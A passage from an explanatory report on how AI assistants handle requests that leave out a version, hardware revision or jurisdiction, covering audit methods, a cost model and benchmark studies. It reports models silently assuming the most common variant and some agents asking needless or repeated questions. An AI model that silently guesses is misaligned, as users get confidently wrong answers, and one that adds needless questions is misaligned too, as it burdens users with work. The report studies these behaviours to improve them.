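| Which OpenWrt file do I install on my Archer C7? | Which revision it assumes, and whether it says so |
| How many Ethernet ports does my Archer C7 have? | Whether it raises the revision when it doesn't matter |

Closely matching the ambiguous and clear questions keeps other differences out of the result. When Itai and colleagues computed their direction from questions in separate datasets, it consistently affected the model less than when they used matched pairs. The auditor also has to remove the variant from everything the model can read. Huang and colleagues, who built AM-Bench, checked the tool descriptions, tool outputs and error messages as well as the request, because an agent could recover the missing detail from any of them. In a coding test, an assistant could likewise recover the library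 version from a leftover project file that names it.

Before each group is used, a person should check that the shortened prompt still reads naturally and that at least two variants have different correct answers. Orchid's curators applied similar criteria to 1,312 rewritten requirements. Inspecting and revising them took over 246 hours, or about 11 minutes each.

The prompts that name the variant show what the assistant can do when the request is complete. In AM-Bench, agents with full instructions succeeded in only 76.5% of runs, so the auditor can't blame every failure on an incomplete request. If an assistant gives the wrong file even for "Archer C7 v1", asking the user for the revision would not have helped.

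The auditor then runs the prompt without the variant several times and records which variant each reply assumes and whether the reply discloses that assumption. Identifying the assumed variant may take an annotator, as in Wang and Suresh's audit. The disclosure record should have separate labels for a clarifying question, a stated assumption, a branched answer and no disclosure.

Not every question should count as a clarifying question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) paired 500 shortened reports of software problems with the full originals and accepted a question only if it asked for something that the shortened version left out. In two examples quoted in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked whether to use first-quarter data for the 2025 financial year or the calendar year, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked what format the output should have. If the missing detail is the period, only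 GPT-5.2's question would count under that rule.

The auditor doesn't know which revision a real user would own, but can report the risk for each one. Suppose that in ten replies to the prompt without a revision, seven give the v2 file with no label, one gives it and says it is for v2, and two ask which revision the user has. A v1 owner would then receive a silent wrong answer 70% of the time. The rate would be zero for v2 owners, and also for v3 owners because the v3 runs the same file. Averaging across the three revisions would give 23%, which is far below the risk for v1 owners.

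## Choosing between asking, stating an assumption and answering for several variants

An assistant that notices the user hasn't specified a version, model or jurisdiction has five alternatives to guessing silently. It can find the variant in what the user has already supplied, give an answer that holds for every variant, state which variant it assumes, answer separately for several variants, or ask. These options run roughly from least to most demanding for the user, so the assistant can use the first one that fits.

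### Five replies to one request

Take the programmer who asks how to switch off the bias terms in `torch.nn.Transformer` without mentioning a version of PyTorch. Version 2.1 and later accept `bias=False`, but 2.0 doesn't. This loop works in both. It sets every bias in a newly created transformer to zero and stops training from changing it:

```python
for name, param in transformer.named_parameters():
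    if name.endswith("bias"):
        torch.nn.init.zeros_(param)
        param.requires_grad_(False)
```

The table gives a good reply of each kind.

| Option | Reply |
|---|---|
| Find the variant | "Your `requirements.txt` pins PyTorch 2.0.1, which has no `bias` setting, so use this loop after creating the transformer." |
| Give an answer true of all variants | "Run this loop after creating the transformer. It works whether or not your version of PyTorch has a `bias` setting." |
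| State the assumption | "In PyTorch 2.1 and later, pass `bias=False` when you create the transformer." |
| Branch | "In PyTorch 2.1 and later, pass `bias=False`. In 2.0, which has no such setting, use this loop." |
| Ask | "Do you have PyTorch 2.1 or later? The method changed in that version. To check, run `print(torch.__version__)` in your program." |

An assistant can look for the variant without any effort from the user, but the evidence may be inconclusive. A project file that specifies `torch>=2.0` allows both versions, and a pinned version may differ from the one installed. The first reply therefore mentions the file, so that the programmer can object if it's out of date. Weak clues need more caution. Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants not choose a country's rules from the input language alone, and that they ask for the location when it is missing or state the scope of the answer.

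Sometimes the user has already given the variant in an earlier message. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions working in the Northeast division and later asks when the services of "this division" are available. Asking which division would only annoy the user. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol written rules for when to ask, it asked a needless question in 41 of 79 such cases. They had picked these cases because they look ambiguous, so the rate in ordinary conversations is probably much lower.

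An answer that is true of all variants avoids the problem, but it may be worse than one written for the user's variant. The loop is clumsier than `bias=False`, and the SciPy function in the earlier normal distribution example worked with every version of PyTorch but was no use for training. For some requests, little is true of all variants. An account of unemployment insurance that holds in every country would leave out the amounts and deadlines that a claimant needs. The assistant also has to be sure that its answer holds for every variant, which the 30-day housing deadline in the earlier example did not.

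A stated assumption works best when it gives the whole range of versions or models that the answer covers. Someone using PyTorch 2.3 can't tell whether advice for "PyTorch 2.1" applies to them, but "PyTorch 2.1 and later" makes it clear that it does. The assumption should also come before the instructions, since someone installing firmware, for example, may finish before they read a warning at the end.

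A branched answer can have fewer branches than there are variants, because some variants share an answer. PyTorch has had many releases since 2.0, but the question about bias terms has only two answers, so the reply needs two branches. An answer about OpenWrt files for the Archer C7 can cover the v2 and v3 in one branch, because both use the same file. Sometimes one sentence can give every answer. He et al. cite a question from AmbigQA about who took control of the Italian government in 1922. AmbigQA's annotators treated "Benito Mussolini" and "the Fascists" as separate answers, but a chatbot can give both.

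When asking a clarifying question, a good assistant explains why the answer depends on the variant and how the user can find out which one they have. It can also give a provisional answer along with the question. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights and asks for corrections before booking anything.

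### Helping the user find the variant

A user who doesn't know which variant they have can't answer a question about it or check a stated assumption, so either reply needs to include instructions for finding out.

For the Archer C7, an assistant could write, "The hardware version is on the label on the bottom or back of the router, for example 'Ver: 2.0'. The firmware version on the settings screen is a different number." If the owner finds two conflicting hardware numbers, as the owner of the Archer AX50 did, the assistant can ask for a photo of the label or suggest checking with the manufacturer before installing anything, but it shouldn't pick one of the numbers itself.

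For a Python library, the safest check is to print the version from inside the program that will use it. A computer can have several Python installations, and a terminal command may report the version from the wrong one. PyTorch may print something like `2.0.1+cu118`, where the part after the plus sign describes the build. The assistant should say which part matters, because a user who has never seen a version number may not know that 2.0.1 counts as 2.0.

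For legal questions, asking about the situation is often more useful than asking about the person. If someone lives in London and rents out a flat in Cardiff, "Where is the flat?" is a better question than "Where do you live?" People can also answer it without knowing that England and Wales have different rules on renting, because the assistant can work out which law applies from the city.

### A rule for comparing the costs

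*Scope services when in doubt*, a design guideline for AI products from Microsoft, takes the case of an assistant that makes phone calls and isn't sure whom to call. Asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can cost less than calling the wrong person. A simple calculation extends this comparison to stated assumptions. It uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the user means the default variant.
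- L is the loss from a wrong answer that the user doesn't notice.
- c is the cost of a clarifying question, mainly the user's time.
- s is the cost of a stated assumption, mainly a few more words to read.
- d is the chance that the statement exposes a wrong assumption to the user.
- r is the cost of repair once the user sees the mismatch, such as asking again.

The expected costs are then

silence = (1 − p)L

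stating the assumption = s + (1 − p)[(1 − d)L + dr]

asking = c

Every user loses s to the extra words. Of the users with a different variant, those who miss the mismatch suffer the full loss L, and those who notice it lose only r. The table shows three cases with c = 1, s = 0.1, d = 0.7 and r = 2. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Case | Silence | Stating | Asking | Cheapest |
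|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8, L = 20 | 4.0 | 1.58 | 1 | Ask |
| p = 0.8, L = 3 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 1 | State the assumption |
| p = 0.99, L = 3 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1 | Just answer |

For the first case, the cost of stating is 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2) = 1.58.

Subtracting the second formula from the first shows when a label is worth adding. Stating the assumption beats silence if

(1 − p) × d × (L − r) > s

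Stating an assumption helps little when the default is almost always right, when users are unlikely to notice that the assumption doesn't fit their situation, or when a wrong answer does little harm beyond the effort of fixing it. For example, if code for the wrong version fails immediately with a clear error, the programmer can ask again.

With p = 0.8 and the other values unchanged, silence is the best choice when L is below about 2.7, a stated assumption when L is between 2.7 and 10.3, and a question when L is higher. With p = 0.99, those boundaries rise to about 16 and 295. A question can therefore be worth asking even when the default is right 99% of the time, if the loss is large enough. If firmware for the wrong revision would ruin the router and L is 500, the total expected loss is 5 for silence, about 1.6 for a stated assumption and still 1 for a question.

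The value of d depends on how the assistant words the label. Suppose p is 0.8, L is 8, and "for hardware version 2" alone exposes a wrong assumption only 20% of the time, because few owners know that revisions exist. Stating the assumption then has an expected loss of 1.46, only slightly better than the 1.6 for saying nothing. If a second sentence about the sticker doubles s to 0.2 but raises d to 0.7, the expected loss falls to 0.96, slightly below that of asking a question.

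### Where the rule needs adjusting

The formula for asking holds only if the user knows the variant. If half of the users in the first case don't, and the assistant then falls back on its default without comment, the average total for asking rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. A question that explains where to find the version might take more of the user's time, say 1.5, but if everyone can then answer it, the total stays at 1.5.

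The rule also treats each request separately. In the second case, stating the assumption is the best option for a single request. But if the programmer goes on to ask ten questions about the same project, the ten labels add up to 1 before counting any errors, the same as one question at the start that settles the version for the whole conversation. An assistant that expects a long exchange therefore has more reason to ask early, provided it remembers the reply.

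Branched answers need a separate formula. If the user knows their variant and the reply covers it, the only added effort is the extra reading. Suppose each additional answer adds 0.3. Giving two answers then adds 0.3 and giving five adds 1.2, so branching is better than asking a question when there are at most four different answers. With only two, it would also be better than asking in the first case in the table. Branching quickly becomes less useful as the answers get longer, for example when the user has to look through three complete installation guides to find the one they need.

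p is the hardest number to estimate, since neither a variant's overall popularity nor the model's own confidence is a reliable guide to what the people asking mean. A developer with no usable estimate can instead calculate the value of p at which asking and stating an assumption are equally good. In the first case, that value is about 0.88, and asking is better below it. The developer then only has to judge whether the default is right more than about 88% of the time.

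A single value of L can also hide who bears the loss. If users with the rarer variant would lose the most, as when an immigrant misses a deadline for benefits, L should reflect their loss rather than a typical user's.

### Three existing designs

In 2026, He and colleagues at IBM Research published a design in which the form of the reply depends on the number of options. They released it with about 3,900 conversations for training and testing models.

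| Options | Form of the reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Name each option with a brief answer, then ask | Where Spanish, Italian and Xhosa are official languages, when the user asked about "this language" |
| 4–8 | Name the options without answers, then ask | Four fast-food chains, when the user asked about "the fast food chain" |
| More than 8, or no clear list | Ask an open question | Which American poet the user means |

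The first form is a branched answer with a question added, so a user who recognises their option doesn't need to reply. The limits of three and eight are design choices, and the researchers did not test whether users prefer them to others. For near-identical variants, it would make more sense to count distinct answers rather than options. The published rule would produce only a list of names for the five revisions of the Archer C7, even if two short answers covered all five.

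The system checks for ambiguity twice, once from the conversation alone and once after retrieval. The second check catches requests that seem clear until the system retrieves documents. One user asks whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken, and the retrieved passages describe Welsh, Breton and Cornish. Similarly, "my Archer C7" sounds like one product until a search returns pages for several revisions.

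A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on these conversations, correctly decided whether to ask a clarifying question in 96.6% of 383 test cases. GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had only written instructions, reached 79.4% and 73.1%. GPT-4o failed to ask about roughly half of the ambiguous requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked about 93% of them but also asked too often when the request was clear. The trained model had an advantage because its training conversations were built in the same way as the test. However, a similar small model still scored above 90% on banking and telecommunications, which were not in its training data.

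Those scores don't show whether a question offers the right choices. After retrieval, GPT-5.6 Sol named on average only 64% of the reference options in the questions it correctly asked, compared with 91% for the trained model. Someone with a v5 router who is offered only v1 to v4 could be misled into picking the nearest. Adding "or another version" would help, as would taking the list from a catalogue instead of from whichever passages the search returned.

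*Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal assistant that always asks for the location first, by having the user select it when submitting a question. This makes sense in law because the answer nearly always depends on the location. A fixed list can also prevent replies that are too broad, such as "the UK" when the options are England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland.

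A small language model then checks whether the question lacks other facts. If it does, the system gives the user multiple-choice questions until it has enough information to search for the relevant laws. It learns which facts matter from a network of facts and legal rules extracted from past cases. The researchers hid some of the facts in each case and trained the system to predict them. This design suits people who don't know the law, since they can recognise their situation in a list even if they would not have thought to mention it. But they must answer every question before they get any advice.

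A single request for scientific code can involve many assumptions. In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, Hammad and Nojiri (2026) present a tool for particle physicists that inspects the description of an analysis before a model writes the code. It picks out at most three ambiguous phrases that could change the result. For each one, it explains the ambiguity, asks a question and offers two readings, with the recommended or conventional one first if there is one. For example, "exactly one lepton" could mean one electron or muon in total, or a separate requirement for each type.

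The limit of three keeps the list short, but the tool often chose badly. Hammad and Nojiri ran a general version of it ten times with each of six models. They judged 38 of the 172 resulting reports useful, 79 partly useful and 55 off target. Qwen2.5-72B did best, with 17 useful reports out of 30, and Qwen2.5-7B had only one. These are small or fairly old models, and every run used the same description. Most of the off-target reports concerned the order in which the program applies its selection criteria, so a developer could improve the tool by telling it which kinds of ambiguity matter in the field.

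This part of the tool, the Golden Axe Oracle, is named after Aesop's fable of a woodcutter who drops an ordinary axe in the water. A goddess asks him whether it was the golden one or the silver one. Offering users two readings has the same weakness, because they may mean neither. A third option that lets them describe what they meant would cover this.

The tool also has a component that reads the finished code and lists how it computes each requested quantity. This can reveal a choice nobody had noticed, such as which group of particle jets a test applies to. An assistant could similarly identify versions by checking which functions its code calls and looking up which releases contain them. The version label would then be based on the code rather than the model's memory. However, Hammad and Nojiri found recurring mistakes in their component's descriptions, so a lookup in a package's records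 would be more reliable than another model's summary.

### What developers tell their models to do

When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the assistant to offer "a robust answer or a safe guess" where possible. The assistant should also state its assumptions and ask the user questions "as appropriate". The loop for removing bias terms is a robust answer because it works whichever version the user has. In the same section, OpenAI tells the assistant to consider context and the user's history, which may include the missing variant. These instructions cover every option in the list above except branching.

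The words "as appropriate" leave open when to ask, though other passages give some guidance. The assistant should avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions", but when it acts on the user's behalf and the goal is unclear, it should minimise irreversible costs. This is close to the cost rule, in which a large L favours asking. OpenAI also warns that repeatedly confirming trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. Unnecessary questions would then waste time and lead people to stop reading the ones that matter.

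According to another passage, the assistant should assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". This doesn't seem to justify assuming the most common variant, because owning a v2 router or living in the United States is a fact about a person's circumstances, not a goal or preference.

These quotations come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither summary mentions a change to the rule on unclear requests, but both mention other small edits, so the current wording may differ slightly.

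The rule's level of authority also matters, because a company that builds on a model may instruct it to give a single answer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline in the February 2025 version. Guidelines have the lowest level of authority. The October passage on unclear intent is in a section with the highest level, which no developer or user can override. Even so, a developer could argue that questions are not "appropriate" in a product designed for quick answers.

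*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith for Anthropic's Claude models, instructs Claude to ask for clarification when there is "genuine ambiguity" and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. It doesn't define genuine ambiguity or list software versions and jurisdictions as examples. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but they accept that clear rules make sense when errors are serious enough. By that reasoning, a firm rule to check the hardware revision before giving firmware instructions would be easier to justify than a rule to ask for the version of every library.

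Anthropic also wants Claude to be helpful, but not in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". Listing ten possible assumptions might water an answer down, but adding a short label such as "in England" doesn't. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. OpenAI's models may not always follow its rules either, since models from both companies rarely asked questions in the tests described earlier.

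### Evidence from users

Developers could choose between labels and questions more confidently if they knew how people respond to each. In a blind test by Yao and colleagues, 100 users compared the team's legal assistant with GPT-4o and two commercial legal chatbots. They rated its accuracy at 4.8 out of 5, against 3.2 to 3.8 for the others, and 90% said they would choose it for their own legal problems.

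This suggests that users will accept several questions before getting legal advice, but it doesn't show that the questions caused the high ratings, because the assistant also searched a legal database and wrote a longer analysis with suggested next steps. Accuracy ratings from people without legal training are also weak evidence, since they may not recognise when an answer applies the wrong law. None of the systems compared answered the same questions by stating an assumption instead, so the ratings can't show which approach works better.

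To compare these approaches directly, researchers would give each participant a known variant, such as a router labelled v1, and a task that depends on it. They would randomly assign participants to an assistant that answers without stating its assumption, states its assumption, answers for several variants or asks, while keeping the rest of the answer the same. They would then record whether each person chose the right file and how long it took. The share of v1 owners who reject an answer labelled "for hardware version 2" would estimate d directly, and the extra minutes spent on labels and questions would give s and c. Some participants should start without knowing that revisions exist, since a label that works for experts may mean nothing to them.

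## What happens when models ask more questions

Most studies of models that ask more questions simulate the user, usually with a language model that has the missing detail and supplies it on request. A simulated user always replies at once. A real user, such as the owner of an Archer C7 router, may have to unplug the device and turn it over to read the label, or may ignore the question. The studies therefore probably make asking look easier than it is, though none of them measured how much this difference matters.

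### Asking in a conversation

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, a study by Microsoft researchers, tests models in conversation with a simulated user. For each question with several valid answers, the researchers choose one as the answer the user wants and list the details that single it out. The simulated user can reveal only those details. If the model asks about one of them, the user supplies it, and if the model asks about anything else, the user replies, "Please proceed with your best judgment." If the model answers for the wrong meaning, the user states the detail it got wrong. The conversation ends when the answer fits every detail, or after ten turns.

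The study counts three faults, which it calls dissatisfaction signals:

- A *wrong assumption* is a detail that the user has to correct because the model answered without asking about it.
- A *repeated question* asks about something the model has already asked or the user has already settled.
- An *irrelevant question* asks about something that makes no difference to this user.

Irrelevant questions count for less early on, when the model knows little. Each one adds

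1 / I^(1 − r/n)

where I is the number of possible meanings, n is the number of details that identify the right one, and r is how many of those details the model already has. With two meanings and one detail, an irrelevant question counts as a half before the model has that detail and as one afterwards.

The researchers tested models on 3,649 intended meanings of 1,142 AmbigQA questions, and on ambiguous requests for database queries and charts. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, usually answered straight away when the prompt didn't mention ambiguity. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. The table shows the AmbigQA results, with the three faults given as averages per conversation.

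| Approach | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Conversations with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 31.8% |
| Consider whether a question is needed | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 30.3% |
| Intent-Sim | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 29.6% |
| Always ask, never assume | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 24.6% |
| Tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 39.5% |

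Telling the model to always ask removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversations. The model often split a settled point into finer ones, or asked the user to confirm something it had already understood. Intent-Sim, a method that has the model ask a question when simulated users would mean different things, did no better than giving no instruction. The two differed by about two points, which is within the variation the researchers saw when they reran the tuned prompt.

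To write the tuned prompt, the researchers had a coding assistant review 600 conversations and draft rules against the recurring mistakes. Half of the conversations had no instruction, and half had the instruction to always ask. Under the tuned prompt, the model should ask everything at once and accept the first answer as final. Two other rules conflict when the user hasn't specified a variant. The model should not ask about anything with "a clear conventional default", but it also should not settle on the best-known reading. The most common hardware revision, for example, could be both the conventional default and the best-known reading.

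The effect of instructing models to always ask questions varied by task. For charts, the instruction raised the share of conversations with no fault from 19.9% to 29.6%, close to the tuned prompt's 32.0%, and added only half a turn. The researchers point out that the data table limits what a chart request can mean. Questions about a router with five revisions might work equally well, since there are also few possibilities. But database queries draw on fixed tables too, and for them the instruction cut the share of conversations with no fault from 36.0% to 17.4%.

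The figure of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation counts both stated and unstated assumptions, so it doesn't measure the rate of silent variant confusion. The AmbigQA prompt also told the model to mention its assumptions. The researchers treat a branched answer as a series of separate assumptions. Their results therefore compare asking with assuming, and can't show whether labelling an answer with its assumption would have served the user as well as asking a question.

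The simulated user also notices every wrong assumption. In the cost rule from the previous section, this means that d, the chance that the user spots the mismatch, is 1. The user's corrections eventually supplied the missing details, which is probably why asking more didn't make the final answers more accurate (59.8% with the instruction to always ask, 63.5% with no instruction). A real user who receives firmware instructions for the wrong revision may never make that correction.

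Every question in the test was ambiguous, and the model was told this in both the instruction to always ask and the tuned prompt. The scores therefore don't reflect the drawback of asking needless questions about clear requests.

Some of the wrong assumptions closely resemble those made when a user doesn't state a jurisdiction. The paper describes a "default entity trap", in which models choose the dominant reading of a question, such as the US over the UK. Whether a conversation went smoothly also depended heavily on which meaning the simulated user had in mind, so an average can hide poor results for users who meant the rarer one.

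### Agents that ask too much or too little

A wrong assumption can spread when an agent works through a long task. If the agent assumes PyTorch 2.1 at the start, it may write a dozen files that depend on that version before anything fails.

*LHAW* tested this kind of work by removing one or two details from tasks that agents could otherwise do at least partly, then giving the agents a tool to ask a simulated user questions. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which requires agents to combine online tools; SWE-Bench Pro, which has them repair real software; and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. The table shows how often three models asked questions and the percentage of tasks with missing details that they solved in at least one of three attempts.

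| Model | Asked, MCP-Atlas | Solved without and with the tool | Asked, SWE-Bench Pro | Solved without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42 → 74 | 81% | 69 → 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39 → 71 | 11% | 79 → 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44 → 65 | 0% | 73 → 72 |

The study's judge criticised GPT-5.2 for unnecessary questions more often than it did the other two models. But GPT-5.2 was also the only one of the three to gain anything from the tool on software repairs, because the others hardly used it. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, though Claude asked less than half as many questions. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much therefore depends on how much each question burdens the user, which the paper leaves for future work.

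One sentence about the user can change how often a model asks questions. When the prompt described a supervisor who was waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 MCP-Atlas trials, and its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points higher than with no user. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points, roughly half as much per question as the first 124. A developer could use such a sentence to adjust how often an assistant asks, though a real executive might answer less carefully than the simulated one.

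The judge also faulted the wording of the questions in nearly all the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked something, most often because the model combined several questions in one. The tuned prompt in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* encourages combining questions. A programmer would probably find "Which versions of Python and PyTorch do you have?" easier than two separate interruptions, but someone who doesn't know where to find either number may not. Simulated users can't show whether combined questions are easier for people, because answering them takes a simulated user no extra effort.

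LHAW lists an unspecified version among its examples of missing information, but it excludes the clearest cases of models silently answering for the wrong variant. The researchers discarded a task if every attempt reached the same wrong result and a judge decided that this result satisfied the shortened request. They reasoned that removing the detail had created a new, valid task. So the benchmark would drop a task if every attempt wrote correct code for version 2 when the user had version 1.

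### When the answer comes too late

An agent also has to decide when to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* proposes a simple limit on the value of a late answer:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

Asking for a missing detail can improve an agent's chance of success less when more of its actions so far depend on that detail. Suppose knowing the library version at the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. If half the agent's actions so far depend on the version, learning it now can add at most 20 points.

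To test this, the researchers took 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks and supplied the missing detail at fixed points, whether or not the agent had asked. They set those points as percentages of the number of actions the agent needed with full instructions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The "input" category covers data sources, files, systems and versions, so it is the closest to a missing variant.

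| Missing detail | Never told | Told at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Told from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the user's goal helped little unless agents learned it almost immediately. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without more detail, all three models in the example produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When told 10% of the way through that the user wanted CSV, a common spreadsheet format, they produced it from the start. By 90%, they had already finished in the wrong format. A missing input did less damage early on, partly because agents could sometimes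 find it by exploring a database. A coding agent can likewise inspect the installed version of a library.

According to the paper's abstract, an agent that gets an answer after the midpoint of a task does worse than one that gets no answer. The software repair results contradict this, because agents succeeded more often with an answer than without one, even when it came 90% of the way through. The formula assumes that an agent can't undo its actions, but an agent can usually rewrite code. That assumption fits firmware better, since it may be too late to ask for the hardware revision after installing the wrong file.

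These figures are rough. Each row of the table is based on 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and some rates are higher than when the agent had the detail from the start. For missing inputs, answers did not produce a statistically significant gain at any point in the task.

In the sessions described earlier, agents working on TheAgentCompany's tasks decided for themselves whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work, and Claude 50%. The researchers consider this too late to ask about a missing goal, but they base that on the MCP-Atlas results. On TheAgentCompany, success rates were low, and it made no clear difference when agents got an answer about the goal.

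They also call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". The label is hard to justify from the 52% alone, since every task lacked something and the prompt warned that critical information might be missing. LHAW's trials on tasks from the same simulated company produced much higher rates of 87%, 79% and 32% for the same three models. How often a model asks evidently depends on the details of the test as well as the model.

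### Missing details and ambiguous ones

AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues' test of five models in four harnesses, compares requests that leave out a detail with requests that state it ambiguously. With full instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. The table shows their success rates when one kind of detail was ambiguous or missing, and the researchers' estimates of how much answers to the agents' questions would have added.

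| Detail | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing | Estimated gain when ambiguous | Estimated gain when missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.6 points | 24.1 points |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 6.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Restriction | 33.7% | 0.0% | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |

The gains are estimates because nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked one, the researchers replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. This assumes that the user would supply every missing detail and that the agent would then work as well as if it had those details from the start. A real reply might be partial or wrong.

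Leaving a detail out did more harm than making it ambiguous, but a missing goal was the easiest gap to notice. Agents asked about it often enough that answers would have raised the success rate to an estimated 36.6%, above the 31.6% for an ambiguous goal. When a restriction was missing, agents could still finish the task, and the estimated gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked about it in only about one run in 20.

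The context tasks most closely resemble choosing among documents for several variants. In one, the agent writes a sales report. The full instructions limit it to the authoritative data, while the ambiguous version refers to "the available task sources", which include an archive. Agents used about 70% more tokens on average when the context was ambiguous, perhaps because they compared possible sources. The version with missing context also omitted how to submit the report, so choosing the wrong source doesn't fully explain its low success rate.

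The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates when instructions were complete, but the lowest of the five models when details were ambiguous or missing. Switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success rate on incomplete tasks by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A company that wants to know whether its assistant asks for a missing version therefore has to test the finished product, not just the model.

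### Training models to ask useful questions

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to question the user before a separate coding agent starts work. They first studied what information is missing from reports of software problems. Among 112 reports that experts had judged badly underspecified, only 3% lacked the software version or other details of the user's setup. But when those details were missing, the effect on the agent's success appeared to be comparatively large, ranking third among six categories of missing information. That ranking is uncertain because the estimates overlap.

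The training reward is the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

reward = ¼ (new + varied + answerable + relevant)

- *New* is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- *Varied* falls when questions resemble each other or those for other reports.
- *Answerable* is the share whose answers appear in the original, complete report.
- *Relevant* is higher for the kinds of information most strongly linked to success.

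Scoring follows that order and stops, with no reward, if a set of questions fails any stage. This prevents the model from earning points for a question that is easy to answer because the user has already answered it.

The second score could discourage models from asking about a variant when they should. "Which version do you have?" is a good question for many reports, but the researchers list broad questions about versions among the templates they wanted to prevent. Even so, 16% of the trained model's questions were about versions and setup, compared with 20% of GPT-5's.

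The table shows the results on 250 shortened reports, with a simulated user that drew its answers from the originals.

| Source of the questions | Problems solved | Questions per report | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | n/a |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Trained without the "answerable" score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
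| Trained without the "relevant" score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Complete report | 41.6% | n/a | n/a |

The trained model matched GPT-5 while asking about 40% fewer questions. It scored 1.2 points higher, but that is a difference of three problems, so the reduction in questions is the more meaningful result.

Even the best models mostly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that the original report is only a stand-in for what a person knows, and real users might know more or less. Users should be able to answer questions about variants more often than average. The paper lists "Which Python version?" as answerable and "What is the optimal version?" as unanswerable.

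The paper concludes that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent, because removing the "answerable" score cut success to 24.4%. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable just as rarely but led to 29.6% success, so something else about the questions must have changed too.

A question can be answerable and still not help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of a travel assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't affect the choice, whereas asking when they need to arrive could decide it. The researchers define the value of a question as

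value = expected result after asking − expected result if the agent carries on

In the worked example about the invented library, the model assumed version 1, which was right for 40% of users. If it can write code for both versions, asking which version the user has raises success from 40% to 100%, so the question is worth 60 percentage points. The question is worth nothing if the relevant function is the same in both versions, or if the model writes version 1 code whatever the user replies.

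During training, the researchers estimate this value by continuing a conversation several times from the same point, with and without a question. They use the results to train both the agent and a small controller, which predicts the value of each possible question. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The value of a question changes during training because the agent gets better both at using answers and at working without them. Freezing the controller early lowered average scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

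With Qwen3-4B, the method had the best average score in all ten of the paper's settings. On IN3, which tests whether an agent asks about incomplete instructions and goes ahead with complete ones, the trained agent was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model, 73.1% for Intent-Sim and 77.5% for the best competing method. On questions with missing information, it answered 48.4% correctly but cleared up every missing point in only 34.9%. It therefore got some answers right without clearing up everything the user had left out, as when an assistant happens to guess the right version.

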